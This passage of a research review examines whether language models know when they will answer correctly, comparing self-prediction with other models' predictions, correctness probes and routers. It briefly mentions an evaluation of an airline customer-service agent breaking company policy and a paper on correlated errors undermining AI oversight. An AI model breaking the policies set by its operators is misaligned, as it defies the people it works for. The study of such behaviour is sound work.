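A null result is more informative where models differ more. On an evaluation of demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, the model-specific share was 0.76. When models saw the exact cases, their predictions of their own bias had a correlation of +0.26 with their actual bias, and so did their answers to the same question about AI in general. Because so much of the behaviour was model-specific, this is better evidence that the models weren't using much knowledge of themselves. It isn't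 conclusive, because their self-predictions added a little to what other models' behaviour could predict (a correlation of +0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26).

The share was highest, at about 0.97, for an evaluation of whether an airline customer service agent breaks company policy. The correlation was +0.11 for the models' predictions about themselves and −0.09 for their predictions about AI in general. That difference favours self-knowledge, but the correlation was higher still, at +0.24, for the average of other models' predictions about themselves, and each correlation was based on only seven tasks.

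More capable models didn't clearly do better. On four evaluations with short text exchanges, predictions from the exact questions had an average correlation of +0.36 for the frontier models and +0.32 for the smaller ones. Asking the frontier models about AI in general instead of "you" did not make their predictions worse. Their reports from a description alone were only 0.02 better, but the confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.17) is too wide to rule out a useful improvement.

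### When one model's confidence predicts other models' failures

If models find mostly the same problems hard, one model's uncertainty may also help predict other models' errors. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested this with eight open models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics datasets. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other models that got it wrong, so the model whose confidence they were studying didn't affect the measure.

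One signal was how often a model changed its answer when a problem was reworded. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E for a problem about a complex number. Given seven versions with the same meaning, including one laid out as a dialogue and one in Chinese, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. Only four of the 21 pairs of answers agreed, so its inconsistency score was 17/21, or 0.81. Six of the eight models had failed the original problem, and Qwen's inconsistency hinted at this difficulty even though its original answer was correct.

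The table shows how well each signal's ranking of the problems matched their difficulty for the other models. For every signal, a higher value means greater uncertainty.

| Signal from one model | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency when the problem is reworded | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Variety of answers over repeated attempts | 0.509 | 0.508 |
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Rating of how hard the problem is for a strong AI model | 0.466 | 0.390 |
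| Stated chance of answering incorrectly | 0.386 | 0.293 |
| Average uncertainty about each token | 0.236 | 0.262 |

Each row is based on four to eight models, so small differences in rank mean little. The stated chance is the most relevant to answerless prediction, because the model sees only the problem when it estimates whether it would answer correctly. Its estimates correlate with other models' failures. An experimenter who compared them only with the model's own results could mistake this general sense of difficulty for self-knowledge.

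The signals tracked difficulty even among problems the model answered correctly, where inconsistency had a correlation of 0.423 with difficulty on HARP and 0.550 on E2H-AMC. To test for self-knowledge, an experimenter would have to hold difficulty constant instead. If a model's confidence still separated its right and wrong answers among problems that half of the other models failed, shared difficulty couldn't explain all of the model's success at predicting correctness.

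These results cast only moderate doubt on Seo and colleagues' assumption that confidence is almost entirely model-side information, because the signals differ. Seo and colleagues used the probabilities for the first token of an answer to a factual question, whereas the closest signal in the table, average uncertainty per token, covers whole solutions to mathematics problems. That signal also had the weakest link to difficulty.

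"Difficulty for models in general" also depends on which models an experimenter chooses. Bao and colleagues divided their eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared how the two groups ranked the questions by difficulty. The median correlation was 0.818 on E2H-AMC but only 0.463 on HARP. Lucky guesses may account for some of the disagreement on HARP, which is multiple-choice, and four models give only a coarse measure of difficulty. Still, an outside baseline built from one small group of models could miss difficulties that the target model shares with others, making them look specific to the target.

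Shared difficulty alone isn't enough for a router, because a problem that every model fails isn't worth sending to a more expensive one. On E2H-AMC, GPT-5.4 had its largest advantage over two smaller models in the second hardest of four groups of problems, where it got 69% right and they averaged 23%. In the hardest group, it got 33% right and they got none. The smaller models averaged exactly 0% in the hardest group and 100% in the easiest, which suggests that their own results helped define the groups. That would exaggerate the pattern.

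Bao and colleagues then built a router that sends a problem to GPT-5.5 only if a smaller model's answers are moderately consistent when the problem is reworded. In four tests on 280 questions, it beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points, or one to 12 questions.

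## Testing only the questions on which models differ

When models find the same questions hard, self-knowledge can pass for knowledge of another model. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

The two models agree in correctness on 80 questions, with both right on 60 and both wrong on 20. Suppose A can predict perfectly which questions it will get right but has no information about B. If an experimenter asks A to predict B's success, A can give the same predictions it would give for itself. These will be correct 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.76. A will then appear to be good at cross-prediction, even though it is using only information about itself.

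A's predictions about itself would still be better, at 100%, so perfect self-knowledge would show up in a comparison. Weak self-knowledge is easier to miss. If A's signal is related to B's success only through A's own success, then

AUROC for B − 0.5 = (60/70 − 10/30) × (AUROC for A − 0.5)

The first fraction is A's accuracy on the questions B gets right, and the second is A's accuracy on the questions B gets wrong. Their difference is 0.52, so a signal that gives A an AUROC of 0.60 on itself gives it about 0.55 on B. Overlap in which questions the models get right therefore reduces the measured value of the signal by roughly half. The other half disappears if the outsider has a slightly clearer signal about its own success, or is slightly better at judging difficulty from the question. This could explain the near-equal answerless scores that Xiao and colleagues found.

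Agreement between two models makes self-knowledge harder to detect only when it exceeds the level expected by chance. Two models that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions even if their mistakes were independent (0.49 for both right plus 0.09 for both wrong), and A's signal would then be useless for predicting whether B is right.

Stronger models probably share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models choose the same wrong answers more often. On one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for chance agreement and still finds that mistakes become more similar as capability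 rises. If so, a self-advantage becomes harder to detect as models improve, even if their self-knowledge does not decline.

### Reading the same question from different models

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach et al., April 2026) tested whether agreement between models hides self-knowledge. The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size. They answered questions from five datasets. TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual recall (HotpotQA normally comes with documents to read, but the models answered without them). MATH and GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school word problems, test mathematical reasoning. The models could use up to 32 tokens for a factual answer and 2,048 for a mathematical one.

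The experimenters then trained linear probes on activations from the end of each question, with a separate probe for every fifth layer. The activations came from the target, one of the other two models, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model that doesn't answer questions. They trained every probe for a given target on the same graded answers from that target, whichever model the activations came from.

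Their measure, the "premium gap", is the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, usually averaged over layers. Unlike the self-advantage, it doesn't cancel differences in predictor strength, so a gap for a single target is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Using the best of several outside probes also makes the test slightly harder for the target's own probe.

On the full set of questions, outside probes did almost as well as the target model's own probe. In mathematics, they matched it for all three models. On the factual datasets, they matched it for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own probe had a small lead there, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they were probably just better for predicting all three.

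The embedding model's probe did slightly worse than the targets' own probes on facts and about as well in mathematics. This slightly supports the masking explanation, because an embedding model never answers questions, so its probe can't use a signal of that model's own success as a stand-in for the target's. But its training also differs from that of the other models, which might explain the result just as well.

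Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, agreement that an outside model could exploit. Gemma's strength as an outsider therefore has two possible explanations. Gemma might simply encode the difficulty of questions well, and no model might have any private signal. Or every model might have one, with Gemma's being a good enough proxy for the others' to hide them.

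### Removing the questions on which models agree

To separate these readings, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly. In the example, these are the 20 questions that only A or only B gets right.

They still trained the probes on all questions. On the disagreement subset, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe trained there to predict A's correctness from B's activations could learn to invert B's signal about its own correctness. It would then predict A's correctness as well as a probe on the same activations predicts B's. Training on all questions prevents this, but it also has a drawback for the outside probe, discussed below.

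For each pair of models, the subset had 1,588 to 2,320 questions on TriviaQA, 1,592 to 1,802 on HotpotQA, 805 to 973 on Mintaka and 2,519 to 2,967 on MATH, but only 142 to 216 on GSM1K.

On factual questions, the target's own probe now beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Every gap was statistically significant, whether the probes were linear or small neural networks. In mathematics there was no gap with either kind of probe.

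The experimenters also added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, both as a target and as another possible outsider. The table shows each target's AUROC gap, averaged across layers, on all questions and then on the disagreement subset.

| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 → +0.023 | +0.018 → +0.034 | +0.021 → +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 → +0.032 | 0.000 → +0.018 | −0.012 → +0.020 |
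| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 → +0.016 | −0.010 → +0.015 | −0.007 → +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → +0.022 | −0.006 → +0.015 |

With the larger model included, the gaps on the subset run from about zero to +0.034, and nine of the 12 are significant. These tests compare scores across ten folds that share most of their training questions, so the P values are probably somewhat too low. The consistent direction of the gaps is more convincing than any single P value. On MATH, the four corresponding gaps are slightly negative, between −0.004 and −0.011.

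Averaging over layers makes the effect look smaller, because the early layers contribute little to it. When the experimenters used the best layer for each probe, the factual gaps ranged from +0.005 to +0.081.

#### What "about 5%" means

On their project page, Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual result as a gap of about 5%. This is easy to mistake for five points of AUROC or accuracy. It is the share of the outside probe's remaining shortfall from a perfect score that the target's own probe makes up:

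gap closed = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score of 1. That gap is therefore about 0.50 (0.034 / 0.068), so the outside probe scored about 0.50 on the subset and Gemma's own probe about 0.53.

The same arithmetic gives the target's own probe a score between about 0.48 and 0.57 wherever the gap is large enough to calculate from, though rounding makes each estimate uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03. So a probe on the target's own activations, averaged over layers, is only slightly better than a coin flip at identifying which disagreement questions the target gets right. In some cases, such as Llama on TriviaQA, it may be no better, and the gap is between a score near chance and one just below it.

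### What the selection does to each probe

Low scores are to be expected, because the selection is very good at removing general difficulty. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model of test results, a test-taker's odds of success depend on ability minus difficulty. Let the models' abilities be a and b, and the question's difficulty d. The odds that A is the one who is right, given that exactly one of them is, are then

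e^(a − d) / e^(b − d) = e^(a − b)

When one model answers a question correctly and another doesn't, knowing how hard the question is doesn't help predict which model was correct, because both faced the same question.

Real models depart from this rule. The published percentages imply that on the MATH subset, Llama's own probe and the best outside probe both scored around 0.4, well below chance, while the equivalent probes for Gemma scored around 0.65. Some shared cue evidently still influenced the probes and pushed the scores for Llama below chance. It affected the own and outside probes alike, so it didn't create a gap between them.

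#### How the outside probe goes wrong

A private signal in the outside model has a different effect. Suppose A, the target, has no self-knowledge, while B's activations perfectly predict whether B will succeed. A probe on B's activations, trained on all 100 questions, learns to predict that A will succeed whenever B will. This is sensible, since A correctly answers 60 of the 70 questions that B does. But on the 20 disagreement questions, the prediction is always wrong, so the probe's AUROC is 0. The probe on A's own activations has no useful information and scores 0.5.

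A's own probe therefore leads by 0.5 even though A has no self-knowledge, because the gap comes from B's private signal. If B is the target instead, its own probe scores 1 and the probe on A scores 0.5, so the gap is again 0.5. If both models had perfect signals, the gap would be 1. The gap therefore reflects both models' signals, since the target's signal helps its own probe and the outsider's signal misleads the outsider's probe. When the two signals are equally strong, up to about half of the gap may come from the outsider's mistakes.

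*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026, not the Lu who compared verifiers) shows that probes can fail in this way. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors, then judged their own answers. The judgment usually matches the grade, so Lu tested only the cases where a model had rejected its own right answer or endorsed its own wrong one. For example, a model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then assigns a probability of 0.86 to that answer being correct.

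A direction calculated only from the difference between right and wrong answers should rank right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu applied such directions from mathematics to films and vice versa, and in all eight tests they ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher. The directions tracked whether the model endorsed its answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct. The activations come from the end of the answer, so the setting is answerful, but the same problem arises. A probe trained on data where two properties usually agree may track either one, and it can then score below 0.5 when tested only on cases where they differ.

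#### Whether the gap is only a matter of harder questions

Ashuach and colleagues say that on questions where models differ, the outside probes lose a lot of accuracy while the target's own probes keep a consistent lead. They use this result to answer a related objection, that such questions tend to be borderline cases and the activations on them might differ in some way that favours the target's own probe without involving any private signal. They argue that a general shift of this kind should hurt all the probes similarly.

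This reply addresses the idea that the subset is merely harder, but not the idea that the outside probe is misled. Choosing questions on which B's success contradicts A's is bound to hurt a probe that has learned B's success signal, so the outside probe should fall further even if the target has no private signal. Both kinds of probe also fall a great deal. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the percentages imply that the outside probe fell from about 0.73 to 0.50 and Gemma's own from about 0.75 to 0.53. The difference between the two falls is only 0.016.

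A probe on a third model, Qwen, would be a useful control. Choosing questions on which Gemma and Llama disagree gives no reason to expect Qwen's success to match one model's more than the other's. If Gemma's own probe still beat the probe on Qwen on those questions, a misleading signal would probably not explain the lead. The embedding model could serve the same purpose, since it has no success signal to mislead its probe.

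#### Why some private signal must exist

Even with the outsider misled, the gaps are hard to explain unless at least one model in a pair has a model-specific signal. If neither had one, both probes would have only the features of the question and the target's track record. One model might encode those features better, but it would then be ahead both as the target and as the outsider, so there couldn't be a gap in both directions.

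Ashuach and colleagues report that the targets' own probes did better across all the factual datasets and pairs of models. If two models both lacked a private signal, there would be no gap between them, so at most one of the three can lack one. This conclusion is stronger than a single gap would support, but it doesn't show how the signals are divided among the models.

The signals might also reflect something less interesting than a model's knowledge of its own memory, such as how it phrases answers. The grader marked a factual answer right if any accepted name for it appeared in the response. If a model tends to use an abbreviation that isn't on the list, or to reach the 32-token limit before naming anyone, its answer counts as wrong. Its own activations might well predict that habit better than another model's do, which would make them informative about the grade but not about whether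 the model knew the fact.

### What the gap is worth on ordinary questions

In deployment, a predictor can't be applied to the disagreement subset alone, because identifying that subset requires the grades the predictor is meant to predict. A system that warns users about wrong answers therefore has to work on every question they ask.

In the example, A's 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 right–wrong pairs. Only 100 of them, fewer than 5%, have both questions in the disagreement subset. Raising the AUROC within those pairs by 0.034 would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.002. A private signal can also help with the 800 pairs that have one question in the subset. In the remaining 1,200, the two models are either both right or both wrong on each question, and the outsider's signal is just as good. Ashuach and colleagues measured this overall effect on the full sets, where the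 layer-averaged factual gap was about 0.02 for Gemma and between −0.014 and +0.002 for the other three models.

Routing looks like an exception, since a router gains accuracy only on questions that some models get right and others get wrong. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) found that 61.5% of questions split the models this way in a pool of 11 leading models, and 34.7% did in a mixed pool of nine. In the first pool, the best single model was right 65.4% of the time, while a perfect router would have been right 89.3% of the time.

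Varshney and colleagues' router, which predicts each target's success from the activations of open models, gained 10.9 percentage points over the best single model. None of the six models whose activations they tried in this pool was among the 11 targets, so the gain can't come from any target's self-knowledge. A router that used only the text of the question gained 8.3 points. They also report that when a target's own activations were available, another model's activations often predicted its success better. This matches the full-set result in *Masked by Consensus*. Some of these other models were much larger than the targets they predicted.

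The task was easier for these outside predictors than for those tested on the disagreement subsets. The 11 models answered questions from ten benchmarks, and a router can learn from their records that one model is better at code and another at science. Ashuach and colleagues compared similar models within one dataset at a time, where such differences are smaller. A router choosing between two similar models for trivia might benefit from using both models' activations, but a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC would rarely change its choice.

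### Facts and mathematics

The contrast between facts and mathematics is easier to interpret on the disagreement subset than on the full set, because a private signal in the outside model can hide a gap on the full set but can only widen one on the subset. The absence of a gap on MATH is therefore evidence against private signals in either model of a pair, at least at the end of the question. Each subset has more than 2,500 questions, so chance is also unlikely to have hidden a gap of 0.03, though it could have hidden one of 0.01.

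GSM1K is much weaker evidence. With the best layer chosen for each probe, outside probes beat the targets' own by 0.145 AUROC for Gemma, 0.090 for Llama and 0.096 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen-3-32B's own probe had a small lead. Each AUROC comes from only 142 to 216 questions, so its standard error is 0.04 or 0.05 if each model is right on half of them, and larger if the split is uneven. Picking the best of several probes and layers also favours those that scored high by chance, which helps the outside probes more because there are more of them. The result gives no reason to expect a self-advantage on word problems, but the size of the deficit isn't reliable.

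#### Where in the network the gap appears

On factual questions, the gap is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers. It becomes reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, which is 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and keeps growing in later layers. On MATH it stays around zero at every depth, and on GSM1K it is mostly negative. Ashuach and colleagues connect the factual pattern to memory retrieval. Early layers mostly process the form of the question, and facts about its subject build up later, so a sign of whether the model has retrieved the right fact should also appear late.

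The pattern fits that account, which also agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something. But the pattern doesn't separate the target model's signal from the outside model's. The outside model also retrieves facts in its later layers, so its probe should become more misleading with depth, which would also widen the gap.

#### Why recall might differ from reasoning

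Ashuach and colleagues explain the contrast as follows. Whether a model has memorized who starred in an obscure film depends on its training data and on chance, and a reader can't tell this from the question's wording. The difficulty of a word problem depends more on the number of steps and how they fit together, which any capable reader can see.

*HARISSA* (2026) provides some evidence for this from another pair of tasks. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, a small classifier that read only the text of a question predicted a model's success with an AUROC of 0.74. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 0.53, close to guessing. Probes on the model's activations before it answered scored 0.81 on BBH and 0.63 on MedQA. The text alone therefore accounted for most of the predictable difficulty in reasoning but very little of it in medicine. However, BBH mixes different tasks,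 so the classifier may have done well just by recognizing which task a question came from.

*Masked by Consensus* also reports an experiment that reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [Concept A], [Concept B], and [Concept C]", and trained probes on the target model's activations for that sentence. The probes kept 54% of the original advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. So for factual questions, much of the signal is how familiar the model is with the people and things in the question. That familiarity is partly public, because some names are famous everywhere, and partly specific to what one model has learned.

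On MATH the probes kept 76%, as much as on trivia. Words such as "eigenvalue" presumably mark a problem as advanced, and every model can read them. On GSM1K the score fell to 0.49, because a phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate how hard the sum is. So the two mathematical datasets lack a gap for different reasons, and the label "mathematics" may be too broad to describe what they have in common.

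The timing of the probe could also explain the contrast. When a model answers in a few words, it has probably done most of its recall by the end of the question, where the probe reads its state. In a long solution to a MATH problem, the error that makes the answer wrong may not happen until halfway through. Other probes that were trained on trivia and read only the question also did poorly on word problems. A model might still have self-knowledge about mathematics that appears only as it works. An experimenter could look for it by repeating the comparison partway through a solution, with the outside model reading the same partial text.

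Separating task type from answer length would require questions such as arithmetic with a one-token answer or factual questions that need a long chain of recall. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test these, and they leave code and common-sense reasoning for later work.

They also don't claim that the models use the factual signal, and their experiments don't test whether a model can report it or refuse a question because of it. As the next step, they suggest pushing a model's activations along the correctness direction and checking whether its answers become more or less accurate as predicted.
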